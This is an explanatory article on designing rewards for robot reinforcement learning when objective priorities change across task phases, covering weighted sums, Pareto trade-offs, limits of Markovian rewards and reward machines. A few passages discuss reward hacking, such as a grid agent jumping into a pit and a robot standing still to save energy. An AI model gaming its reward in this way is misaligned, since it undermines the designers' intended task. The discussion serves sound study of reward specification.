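# Designing rewards for robots when the priority of objectives changes during a task

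## Objectives, weights and phases in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to do a task without written instructions for how to do it. A designer writes a rule that scores what the machine does, the machine tries things out, usually in a simulator first, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Optimal control is an older method used in robotics for the same purpose. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026), optimal control traditionally begins with a mathematical model and designs a control law for it, while reinforcement learning acquires a strategy through interaction and experience.

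This freedom makes the robot's behavior depend heavily on the score. A robot that fits one part into another should work fast, place the part precisely and keep clear of everything else on the bench, but it can seldom do all three fully. The designer has to decide which objective to compromise, and the right choice can change partway through the task.

### How a robot learns from a reward

A learning robot works in short time steps. At each step, its policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions, picks an action. The robot and the objects around it are then in a new state, and a formula turns what happened into a single number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation* gives example code for a simulated arm that has to lift a block. Here the observation consists of the joint positions and velocities, the block's position and orientation,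 and the offset between block and gripper. The action is a set of target joint velocities plus torques for the gripper's fingers.

Training changes the policy so as to raise the return it can expect. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.995, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of its full value; with γ = 0.95, it counts for 0.6%. This matters for a task like assembly because the insertion comes last. A low discount factor shrinks the insertion reward in every earlier decision, so the designer implicitly gives the end of the task a small weight.

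The return of an episode is unknown until the episode ends. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, which is then called the actor. The critic estimates the return to expect from a given state, or from taking a given action in that state. If an action leads to a better outcome than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely. When a designer changes the reward in the middle of training, the critic's estimates still reflect the old reward, so it has to learn again.

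### The reward as a weighted sum

The block-lifting reward in SAPIEN's code has two parts. The first is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the block; it is close to 0 when the gripper is far away and rises to 1 as it reaches the block. The second is 0 while the block lies on the table and grows by 1 for every 2 centimetres of height. The goal is to lift the block, but without the first part the robot would receive no reward until it raised the block by accident.

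Each part is a reward term, a formula that scores one objective at each time step, and an objective is one thing the designer wants from the behaviour. Realistic tasks have more of them. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general formula for manipulation that combines a reward for final success, a term for progress and increments for particular events with penalties for large actions, abrupt joint movements, collisions and elapsed time. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar list, with the same coefficients for every task. In both, the designer multiplies each term by a number, its weight, and adds up the results:

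r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) write that the reward in many practical applications is a weighted sum of terms, and that no systematic procedure exists for choosing either the terms or their weights. They also explain that, because the return is itself the sum of rewards over the episode, the robot maximises a weighted sum of the separate returns for each objective.

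A weight sets how much of one objective a robot should give up to gain some of another. If the robot loses 10 points for each step in contact with an obstacle and 1 point for every step that passes, then, ignoring discounting, the best policy will take a detour of nine steps to avoid one step of contact, but not a detour of eleven. According to *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot learns unsafe policies when the weight on collisions is too low, and avoids all contact, including the contact that the task requires, when it is too high.

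A reward term's influence depends on its scale as well as its explicit weight. SAPIEN's two terms have no explicit weights, but a block held 10 centimetres above the table earns 5 points per step, five times the reaching term's maximum. Dividing the height by 1 centimetre instead of 2 would raise this to 10 points. When terms have different scales, comparing their weights is therefore a poor guide to which objective will dominate.

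### An assembly task in two phases

*Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum* (Tao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives an example of why a single set of weights might not work for a whole task. A robot picks up a part, carries it to its place and installs it. The task has two phases, approach and installation, and the same three objectives apply in both: speed, precision and avoiding collisions.

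During the approach, avoiding contact with other parts comes first, speed second and precision last, because it hardly matters whether the part follows the intended line exactly. Once the robot has reached the target, precision comes first, speed is still second and avoiding contact comes last. Installing a part means pressing it against another one, and a collision penalty that cannot distinguish the socket from a neighbouring component will penalize the robot for this necessary contact.

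Tao and colleagues called the objective "assembly quality" in an earlier version of the same article and "precision" in the journal version. A factory presumably wants quality, and precision is a more or less good proxy for it that a formula can score at every time step. Every reward term relies on a proxy in this way.

Tao and colleagues argue that a reward which stays the same throughout a task cannot guarantee the best performance in each phase. With fixed weights, a millimetre of error is penalised equally in mid-air and at the entrance to the hole. But the argument applies most directly when the terms are fixed too, and a designer can keep the weights fixed while writing terms that switch on and off. *CoorDex* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, uses a flat weighted sum in which a test for whether the hand has grasped the object turns the approach terms off and the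 manipulation terms on. This has the same effect as changing the weights at the moment of the grasp.

### Two meanings of "priority"

The word "priority" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a ranking of which objective should take precedence when two conflict, or a learning order, the sequence in which objectives enter training.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers strict ranking of objectives. The policy must maximise the return on the first objective; among all the policies that do so, it must maximise the return on the second, and so on. If avoiding collisions ranks above speed, no gain in speed can compensate for a collision. In a weighted sum, a large weight alone does not guarantee this, since enough small gains on other objectives can add up to more than the loss.

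The order in which a robot learns its objectives depends on what helps training, and it need not follow their ranking. In the approach phase of the assembly task, for example, avoiding contact ranks first. A robot taught that objective first, on its own, would probably learn to stand still, because a motionless arm touches nothing. It may be wiser to teach the robot to reach the target and add the collision penalty afterwards, even though the penalty ranks highest in the finished behaviour.

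Papers often treat an objective's importance and its place in the learning order as the same thing. In the method of Tao and colleagues, the robot learns higher-priority objectives first, so one list determines both. The method ranks the objectives by the size of the rewards the robot has been collecting for each. The journal version justifies this by the principle of going from easy to difficult, while the preprint says that the robot receives more information about such objectives. Both reasons concern learning and are unrelated to how much the designer cares about, for example, avoiding a collision.

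There is some excuse for mixing learning order with priority, because the method turns each learned objective into a constraint on later training, which gives objectives learned early something like a high rank. Still, in discussing their test, in which an arm pushes a cube off a table, Tao and colleagues remark that the priorities set by hand matched the developers' expectations of performance but were sub-optimal for the robot to learn from. That remark only makes sense if how much an objective matters and when the robot should learn it are separate questions.

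### The wrong optimum, and an optimum not found

A robot may keep doing the wrong thing because it learned badly or because it learned well from a bad reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, separates the two cases on a grid of 25 squares, which is small enough to compute the best policy exactly.

The agent starts in one corner, eight moves from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, every earlier move carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The nearest pit is four moves away, and falling into a pit ends the episode, normally with a penalty. If someone changes that penalty to a reward of 5, the route to the nearest pit has a discounted return of about 4.0. The route to the goal returns 10 × 0.95⁷ minus the discounted penalties for seven moves, which comes to 6.38. The best policy is still to go to the goal, but the learning agent settles on the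 pit because it comes across the pit early and each fall ends the episode before it can discover anything better.

When the pit's reward is raised to 20, the short route is worth 16.86. The best policy is then to jump in, and the agent learns to do so. Jumping in becomes the best policy at a pit reward of about 7.77. An observer would see the agent head for a pit in both cases and could not tell whether the reward was above or below that threshold. Jueng admits to first misreading the milder case as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward.

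In a specification error, the written reward differs from what the designer wants in a way that makes its best policy an unwanted one. In a failure of exploration, the best policy is the wanted one, but the learner does not find it. Both problems occur in robotics, and the terminology can blur them. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for a robot that saves energy by standing still and never learns its task. The paper describes this as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a better one may exist further off. In Jueng's usage, that would be a failure of exploration. It would count as reward hacking only if the energy term were so heavy that standing still earned the highest return available.

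Nobody can compute the best policy for a robot arm the way one can for a grid, but there is a partial test of whether the reward or the search is at fault when a learner gets stuck. If somebody can produce a policy that does the task and earns a higher return under the same reward, the learner's search missed a better policy. *Trajectory First* describes such a case, in which the collision penalty for a button-pressing task is far too high. One learner avoids the button entirely, while another presses it and earns much more. The paper presents this as a misspecified reward, but the search was clearly at fault too. If nobody finds a better policy, either the reward or the search could still be at fault.

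If the optimum is wrong, the designer has to change which behavior the reward favors. Often the reward includes all the right objectives but in the wrong proportions, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls misweighting. In a task with phases, the same weights can suit the approach but not the installation. If the optimum is good but the learner misses it, the learner needs help reaching it, for instance through a different learning order, other starting positions or extra rewards along the way.

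Extra rewards need care, because they can move the optimum as well. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) draws the line using a classical result of Ng, Harada and Russell. A designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the robot, for each move from s to s′, the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode the discounted payments cancel in pairs. If the final state has potential 0, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. Shaping of this form can speed up learning and cannot repair a wrong optimum. (The details matter: the progress term in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation* scales the plain difference of two potentials, without the discount factor inside, and that matches the condition exactly only when rewards are undiscounted.)

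*Positive Safety Margins* instead proposes a cost that begins some distance from an obstacle's surface, so that the best policy keeps its distance rather than nearly grazing the obstacle. Confusing this kind of change to the objective with shaping does harm in either direction. Shaping applied to a wrong optimum brings the robot to the unwanted behaviour sooner. Cutting the energy weight because a robot won't move may get it moving, but with a wasteful gait or a jerky arm that a better search would have avoided.

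### Phases of the task and stages of training

A phase is a part of the task, such as approach or installation, and it recurs in every episode in which the robot reaches it. A training stage is a part of the training run. It may last for thousands of episodes and happens only once.

The papers use "stage" and "phase" almost interchangeably. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, divide movements such as a back-flip into "stages", which are phases in the sense used here. Freitag and colleagues call their method a two-stage curriculum and its parts the first and second "phase", but both words refer to periods of training, so the method is less similar to Kim's than the titles suggest. *CoorDex* describes a task as "single-stage" and then explains how the reward terms produce its "phase structure".

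MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents a simulated cube-lifting task whose reward changes both within an episode and over the course of training. The terms for carrying the cube to its target become active only when the robot has grasped the cube and raised it above 4 centimetres, which can happen in every episode. The penalty coefficients change once, at training step 10,000.

The finished policy doesn't need information about the training stages, but the task phases still occur on the factory floor. If the robot is to give contact the lowest priority during installation and the highest priority a moment earlier, its observations must indicate which phase it is in.

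## Checking whether one fixed set of weights is enough

A policy that can distinguish the approach from the insertion can behave differently in each, even with fixed weights. Fixed weights are therefore worth trying first. A designer can often find out before training whether they will work by listing the behaviours the robot might adopt and roughly estimating how each would score on each objective.

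### A fast approach and a slow insertion

A hypothetical assembly task has two phases, approach and insertion, and two objectives, saving time and keeping the part close to its intended line. In each phase, the robot can move fast, which causes 5 mm of deviation, or slowly, which causes 1 mm. The approach takes 1 s at the fast speed and 4 s at the slow speed, and the insertion takes 0.5 s and 2 s respectively. The designer wants a fast approach and a slow insertion, because a 5 mm deviation is harmless in open space but makes the part miss the hole during insertion.

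This gives four possible policies:

| Approach | Insertion | Total time | Total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | 1.5 s | 10 mm |
| fast | slow | 3 s | 6 mm |
| slow | fast | 4.5 s | 6 mm |
| slow | slow | 6 s | 2 mm |

Suppose the reward subtracts some points for every second and some for every millimetre, with no discounting. Then only the ratio of the two weights matters. It is the number of millimetres the robot should accept to save a second.

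Moving fast during the approach saves 3 s and adds 4 mm, so it is worthwhile if the ratio is above 4/3, or 1.33. Moving fast during the insertion saves only 1.5 s for the same 4 mm, so it is worthwhile if the ratio is above 4/1.5, or 2.67. Any ratio between 1.33 and 2.67 therefore produces a fast approach and a slow insertion. For example, at a ratio of 2, the desired policy has a total penalty equivalent to 12 mm, while the other three have penalties of 13, 14 and 15 mm.

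Fixed weights are therefore enough here, although the designer cares about precision much more in one phase than in the other. The weights set how much precision the robot will give up to save a second, and that limit is the same in both phases. The robot moves fast wherever saving a second loses less precision than the limit. In this task it can do so during the approach, which happens to be where the designer wants speed.

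The result also depends on how the designer writes the deviation term. The calculation above penalizes deviation once per phase, but many rewards penalize it at every time step, so a slow robot accumulates its smaller penalty for longer. If the deviation lasts for the whole phase, the total is 5 mm·s for a fast approach and 4 for a slow one, and 2.5 for a fast insertion and 2 for a slow one. Each second saved by moving fast now adds a third of a mm·s in both phases. The robot therefore moves fast throughout if the ratio is above one third and slowly throughout if it is below, and all four policies tie at exactly one third. No ratio makes the wanted policy the only best one, even though the robot's speeds and deviations have not changed.

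### When another policy dominates the wanted one

If the penalty is again applied once per phase and the slow approach takes 2 s instead of 4 s, the wanted policy still takes 3 s and strays by 6 mm. The opposite policy, a slow approach followed by a fast insertion, now takes 2.5 s and also strays by 6 mm. It therefore dominates the wanted policy on these two measures.

No fixed set of weights produces the required behaviour here. A fast approach now saves only 1 s and adds 4 mm of deviation, so it improves the score only at a ratio above 4, while a slow insertion still needs a ratio below 2.67. The robot therefore moves slowly throughout at ratios below 2.67, approaches slowly and inserts fast (the reverse of what the task requires) between 2.67 and 4, and moves fast throughout above 4. More elaborate scalarisations also fail if they depend only on total time and total deviation and give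 a better score for a reduction in either, because they always rank the reversed policy, with 2.5 s and 6 mm, above the required one.

The designer's wishes and the two policies' deviations in each phase haven't changed. We now know that the designer always cared only about deviation at the hole, not total deviation.

The repair is to count deviation only during the insertion. The wanted policy then scores 3 s and 1 mm. Moving slowly throughout takes 4 s for the same 1 mm, and both policies with a fast insertion stray by 5 mm. Any positive ratio below 2.67 now selects the wanted policy. The repair can also be described as a deviation weight that drops to zero during the approach, but it is more informative to call it a correction to the objective rather than to its weight, because someone who blames the weight will keep tuning it.

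The same comparison works for other tasks with separate phases. For each phase, the designer estimates how much precision the robot loses per second saved. Fixed weights can work if this loss is smaller in every phase that should be fast than in every phase that should be slow. Otherwise, the designer needs to rewrite at least one reward term.

### Undominated policies that no weights select

Even an undominated policy can be impossible to reach with a fixed set of weights. If every policy is plotted as a point, with one objective on each axis, a weighted sum selects the point furthest in a direction set by the weights. That point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the Pareto front as the set of undominated policies and the convex hull as those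 that are best for some choice of weights. A weighted sum therefore misses any policy on the Pareto front that lies inside the rubber-band outline.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives the example of a trader who flies to another planet and back, choosing among three routes for each leg. The indirect route is slow but always succeeds, the direct route is faster but fails 10% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but fails 15% of the time. The trader wants the quickest trip that succeeds at least 88% of the time. Of the nine deterministic policies, which always choose the same route from the same place, the best is to fly out directly and return indirectly. This policy succeeds in 90% of trips and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

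No fixed weighting of success against time selects the wanted policy, because certain success would have to be worth both less than 75 units of time and more than 120. The first limit comes from flying indirectly both ways, which always succeeds and takes 22 units. The wanted policy beats it only if certain success is worth less than 75 units. The second comes from teleporting out and returning indirectly, which succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5 units. The wanted policy beats that only if certain success is worth more than 120 units. A learner that applies the 88% threshold separately at each step also misses the wanted policy. It flies out indirectly and returns directly, which has the same 90% success rate as the wanted policy but takes 19.9 units.

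Fixed linear weights can miss many good trade-offs. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, used a standard benchmark in which a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it. The benchmark's Pareto front was designed with many concave regions. Dornheim trained a learner on a hundred different linear weightings, and it converged to only the two extreme solutions. Dornheim warns that, in practice, balanced solutions may be missing and a small change in the weights may cause a huge change in behaviour. If a robot switches from reckless to timid at some weight, with nothing in between, a concave region may be the cause.

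### Policies that act at random

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reply that linear weights are not the real obstacle. They prove that if policies can be stochastic, choosing among actions with certain probabilities, the set of achievable returns is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Every undominated policy is therefore optimal for some set of non-negative weights. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon, one discount factor for all objectives, and stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

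The trading example shows how randomness removes a concave region of the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues consider a trader who teleports out with probability 0.65, otherwise flies out indirectly, and always returns indirectly. This trader succeeds in 90.25% of trips and takes 13.2 units on average, which beats the best deterministic policy on both objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) had already concluded that a designer needs the full Pareto front only when they require deterministic policies and combine the objectives non-linearly. Otherwise, the policies that linear weights can find are enough.

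But these results concern averages over many episodes. Suppose a robot inserts half its parts slowly, with a deviation of 1 mm, and half quickly, with a deviation of 5 mm. Its average deviation is 3 mm, but if the hole tolerates 2 mm, half the parts fail. Vamplew and colleagues make the same reservation about their own randomised trader, since many problems call for a consistent outcome. Assembly usually does, so the dents in the trade-off curve still matter there.

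A dominated policy also stays dominated when the set of possible totals is convex. If the robot in the invented task can choose its speed at random in each phase, its possible average totals for time and deviation fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four deterministic policies. With the 2-second slow approach, the wanted policy is at the corner where both totals are higher than they need to be, and randomising only adds more policies that beat it.

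Even when a stochastic policy would be acceptable, it may be impossible to set the right weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the achievable set for stochastic policies is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner, where the policy is deterministic. The policies along a face are optimal only at one exact setting of the weights, where they all tie, so the algorithm may return any of them. The invented task behaved this way when deviation accrued at every time step.

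Lu and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for randomness to every objective, which rounds off the faces so that each set of weights has its own best trade-off. On four simulated legged robots, they trained policies that take the weights as an input, and these earned more than two earlier methods that also used linear weights. In tests on a one-legged hopper, a larger bonus made training faster and steadier, but the largest lowered final performance.

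The theorem is only a guide, not a guarantee, for a robot arm that has continuous positions and a neural network policy. Still, it suggests that geometry is only one possible cause when fixed weights give poor results. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) blame the training procedure. Most methods add up the objectives' learning signals before updating the policy, so if an action was good for speed and bad for precision, the two signals partly cancel. In the paper's experiments, this cancellation removed up to 60–65% of the signal's size.

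Ambadkar and colleagues kept linear weights but applied them after processing each objective's update separately, and added a term that pushes the policy to behave differently under different weights. On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, the trade-offs they found covered about twice the area of those found by the best competing method. Both changes contributed to this, and without either one the humanoid's policy collapsed to a single trade-off. If a designer's estimates indicate that a suitable ratio exists but the robot still doesn't learn the wanted behaviour, it makes sense to check the search for problems before the weights.

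### What a single reward can express

The reward formulas so far are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which multi-objective tasks a single Markovian reward can express. They define a task as a complete ordering of policies, so that any two policies can be compared. They hold the robot's states, actions, dynamics and discount factor fixed and prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the ordering only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also reproduces it.

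Many sensible instructions have no exact equivalent in a fixed set of weights, apart from trivial cases. A designer may want to rank objectives strictly, get the best possible result on whichever objective is doing worst, reach as many thresholds as possible, or maximise one objective while keeping another above a limit. Skalse and Abate give an intuition for the worst-objective case. If each action earns a point on one of two objectives, the sensible choice depends on which objective is behind, and therefore on the past. But a Markovian reward always has a best policy that ignores the past.

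The result depends on the strict definition of a task, which makes it less damaging than it seems. Skalse and Abate note that if the designer only needs one particular policy to come out best, a suitable Markovian reward exists for any stationary, deterministic policy. In the invented task, after the slow approach became faster, no combination of total time and total deviation could select the wanted policy, but a reward with a new deviation term could.

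Skalse and Abate prefer the strict definition because a learner in robotics rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the mediocre ones correctly. Even in the first version of the invented task, a ratio of 2 makes moving fast throughout the second-best policy, and a robot that doesn't find the best policy may learn this one and damage the part. Below a ratio of 1.78, moving slowly throughout is second-best, and both policies with a slow insertion rank above both with a fast one. A designer who wants the robot to fail safely should choose a ratio between 1.33 and 1.78, which is less than half of the range that makes the wanted policy optimal.

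Two other kinds of task run into similar limits. The first requires caution about risk. A robot that maximises its average return will prefer an even chance of 11 points or nothing to a certain 5 points. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can make the return from every possible course of events equal to a standard risk-averse score of its original return. The second depends on what the robot could do, such as a requirement that it always be able to get back to its starting position. A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment by working out which states allow the robot to get back, but in general no single reward expresses the requirement in all environments. This is a problem for a robot that learns in a simulator and then works on a real bench, where different states may prevent it from getting back.

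Existing algorithms handle some of these objectives directly, including strict rankings and constraints. The theorem is a reason to use one when the designer literally means "never" or "at least", but not to replace a weighted sum that already ranks the plausible policies correctly.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Lu and colleagues assume that every objective has the same discount factor, as do Skalse and Abate. A designer might want to use different discount factors, for example by training one critic with a short horizon for collisions and another with a long horizon for the finished assembly, then adding their estimates.

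Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example of what can go wrong, in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 points with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play counts for little. Work earns 0.3 points with a discount factor of 0.9. When the two discounted returns are added, endless work is worth 3.00 and endless play is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which is worth 3.20. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice and makes the same plan again, so it plays for ever and gets only 1.00.

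Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He requires the preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, to satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Preferences about future actions must also stay the same when the time comes to act. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. The method must work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence. No Markovian reward can meet all these conditions when the objectives may have different discount factors. When the discount factors are equal, the conditions can all be met, and they justify a weighted sum.

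He fixes this by letting the weights change with time. After each step, the agent multiplies every objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, after one round of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing another round first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. The agent needs only one extra number per objective in its state to keep track of the weights.

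The repair could be worse for a robot than the original problem. Suppose collisions have a discount factor of 0.95 and the finished assembly has one of 0.995. After 100 steps, the weight on collisions relative to the assembly would have fallen to about 1% of its original value, even though a collision would do just as much damage then. Pitis himself argues against letting initial preferences determine behavior far into the future, and proposes resetting the weights at intervals or gradually blending in current preferences. A designer of a short assembly task can usually avoid the question by giving all objectives the same discount factor and expressing urgency through the reward terms.

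When the objectives have equal discount factors, Pitis's axioms also imply that the weights on the objectives must be the same in every state, and so in every phase of a task. A designer who accepts the axioms but wants precision to count for more at the hole than in open space must therefore care about something other than total deviation, and has to include it in the reward.

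## Dividing the task into phases and writing a reward for each

The most direct way to make the reward reflect changing priorities is to divide the task into phases and give each phase its own reward terms. The designer has to choose where to divide the task, find a measurement that marks each boundary, write the terms, make them comparable in size, and let the policy and the critic observe which phase the robot is in. The phases also have to fit together, because the robot starts each one in the position where the previous one ended.

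### The five phases of a back-flip

Kim and colleagues trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, to do a back-flip. The robot should be still and upright before take-off and after landing, but in between it has to leave the ground and turn upside down. They therefore divided the movement at the points where the desired behaviour changes, giving five phases: stand, sit, jump, air and land.

A boundary has to be a test that a computer can carry out at every time step. Here, a command starts the sit phase. The jump phase starts when the robot's body drops below 0.25 m, the air phase when all its feet have left the ground, and the land phase when at least one foot touches down again. Three of the reward terms change with the phase:

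| Phase | Height of the body | Velocity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | close to 0.35 m | no drifting or turning | upright |
| Sit | close to 0.2 m | no drifting or turning | upright |
| Jump | the higher the better, below 0.5 m | fast backward rotation | no sideways tilt |
| Air | the higher the better, below 0.5 m | fast backward rotation | no sideways tilt |
| Land | close to 0.35 m | no drifting or turning | upright |

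The height term is −|h − 0.35| in the stand phase and −|h − 0.2| in the sit phase, where h is the height of the body in metres. In the jump and air phases it is h, as long as h is below 0.5. In the stand, sit and land phases, the balance term penalises the angle between the robot's own vertical axis and the world's. This angle reaches 180 degrees halfway through a flip, so the same term would penalise the robot most when it is correctly upside down. In the jump and air phases, the balance term instead keeps the robot's side-to-side axis level, so the robot can tip backwards but not roll sideways. The terms for low motor torques and a natural posture stay the same in all five phases.

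The sit phase is a good example of a phase whose boundary fits its reward. The reward is highest at a height of 0.2 m and the phase ends at 0.25 m, so a robot lowering itself to increase its reward crosses the boundary before it reaches the target. If the target were 0.3 m, a robot that stayed there would earn the highest sit reward but never start the jump.

Kim and colleagues kept safety out of the reward and wrote it as five costs, each with a limit. For example, the robot's body may touch the ground in at most 2.5% of time steps, on a discounted average. Another cost, with a limit of 0.25, enforces a rule that applies only to the jump: the front feet should leave the ground before the rear feet. Outside the jump, they set this cost to 0.25, so only the jump determines whether the robot keeps to the limit. If the cost were zero in the other phases, the robot could break the rule at every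 step of a short jump, and the long periods of standing still would bring the average back under the limit.

### Bringing the terms to a common scale

Phase-specific terms come in different units. The back-flip's energy term is the negative sum of the squared motor torques, so it would be −1,200 if each of the Go1's twelve motors applied 10 newton metres. Standing at full height when the robot should be sitting lowers the height term by only 0.15. Without rescaling, the robot would mostly learn to save energy.

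Kim and colleagues handle this in their training algorithm, CoMOPPO, a variant of the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. CoMOPPO first rescales each reward separately in each phase so that all of them vary by similar amounts. With a critic for each reward and each cost, it then computes every action's advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost the action led to than the critic expected. Finally, it combines the advantages into one number:

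A = A_R / Std(A_R) − η Σ A_C / Std(A_C)

A_R is the weighted sum of the advantages for the rewards, and A_C is the advantage for one cost. Std is the standard deviation, so each fraction varies by about the same amount whatever its original units. The sum includes only the costs that are currently over their limits, and η sets how strongly they count. A robot that keeps its joints well within their range therefore has no incentive to move them even less, whereas in a weighted sum every reduction would still increase the total. However, dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty about as strong for a small violation as for a large one. Other algorithms adjust the penalty's strength during training, for instance with Lagrange multipliers.

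Rescaling also removes differences in size that the designer intended. If a term is small because it matters little, the designer now has to express this through its weight in A_R.

A simpler solution is to build the terms from functions with known limits. *HLO-AMP* (2026) does this for a robot that moves to a box and lifts it. It passes speeds through tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and heading errors through a bell-shaped curve that lies between 0 and 1. In the approach and lifting phases, the reward is the average of two terms that are each at most 1, so it never exceeds 1 per step.

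To test CoMOPPO, Kim and colleagues trained it and two other algorithms on the Go1's back-flip, with five random seeds each. They gave ordinary PPO one weighted sum of all the rewards and costs. They gave P3O, a version of PPO that penalises violated constraints, the same weighted rewards but kept the costs as constraints. The weights came from the average proportions CoMOPPO had used in its training. Only CoMOPPO learned the flip, while robots trained with the other two algorithms spent most of their time in the sit phase.

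A robot that is still in the sit phase has kept its body above 0.25 m, because going lower would have started the jump. The two baselines therefore stayed above this height, even though their sit reward should have driven them below it. They may have learned that early jumps end in falls and that waiting loses less reward, but the experiment did not test this.

Both baselines used the same phase-specific terms as CoMOPPO, so the comparison tests only how the algorithms combine objectives and handle constraints, not whether dividing the task into phases helps. P3O's failure suggests that treating safety as a constraint was not enough by itself. However, P3O used weights averaged over training, which may suit none of the phases, while CoMOPPO rescaled the rewards in each phase. Isolating the effect of phases would require running CoMOPPO with a single set of terms for the whole flip.

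The method did work for other movements. With new phases written by hand for each task, the real Go1 rolled over sideways and walked on its front legs, and a simulated humanoid did a backflip.

### Letting the policy and critic observe the phase

Suppose an assembly robot is holding a part against a surface and can either press or back off. During the approach, the surface belongs to a neighbouring component, and pressing gives a return of −4. During the insertion, the surface is the edge of the hole, and pressing gives a return of 6. Backing off gives a return of 1 in both phases.

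Suppose pressing is worth −4 during the approach and 6 during the insertion. If the robot's observations are identical in the two phases, a critic that scores actions can only learn an average of these values. When 70% of its examples come from the approach, the average is 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 6 = −1, so the robot learns to back off even at the hole. When 70% come from the insertion, the average is 3, so the robot learns to press during the approach too. If the critic also receives the phase as an input, it can learn the two values separately.

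The policy needs this input as well as the critic. If only the policy receives it, the critic will still assign the highest value to the same action in both phases. A critic that scores only states causes fewer problems without it, because the algorithm compares the critic's estimates with rewards the robot actually received, but the critic's errors still make learning noisier.

Other observations often reveal the phase. Kim and colleagues do not list the phase among their policy's inputs, but the policy they first trained in simulation received the body's height and foot contacts. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first using only the real robot's sensors. The phase boundaries therefore had to be measurable in the simulator, where the reward was computed, but did not need to be measurable on the real robot.

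However, a snapshot of the robot doesn't always show which phase it is in. One velocity term in the back-flip depends on whether the robot has completed its turn, but the body's orientation is the same before and after a full turn. In such cases the robot needs a memory of its phase, usually a row of extra inputs, one per phase, with a 1 for the current phase and 0 for the others. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) used eight such inputs for a furniture-assembling robot, with phases such as reaching, grasping and aligning.

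A reward machine stores the phase and the rewards together. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of states, each with its own reward function, and a rule for moving between them. After every time step, a labelling function L lists the events that have just occurred, such as "the part is at the hole". If the machine is in state u and the robot's action a takes the world from s to s′, the reward and the machine's next state u′ are:

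r = δ_r(u)(s, a, s′)

u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′))

Here δ_r(u) is the reward function for state u, and δ_u is the rule for moving between states. A machine for the assembly task could start in an approach state that penalises contact. When the part is aligned with the hole, the machine moves to an insertion state that rewards depth. If the robot drops the part, the machine returns to the approach state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses a version with two end states, one for success and one for failures the robot cannot undo, such as a broken part.

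With a reward machine, the same movement can earn different rewards depending on what happened before, so the reward is not Markovian in the robot's state alone. It is Markovian in the robot's state and the machine's state together, so both the policy and the critic need the machine's state as an input. Skalse and Abate's limits on Markovian rewards apply to a fixed set of states, and a reward machine adds to that set. A reward machine can express "grasp before lifting", but Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that it cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a location.

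A learner that has access to the machine can also reuse its experience. After each movement, it can calculate the reward and next phase that the movement would have produced in every other phase, and train on all the results. In one of their examples, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. If it wanders into the office without coffee, it gets no reward, but it can still learn how to get there for when it has coffee.

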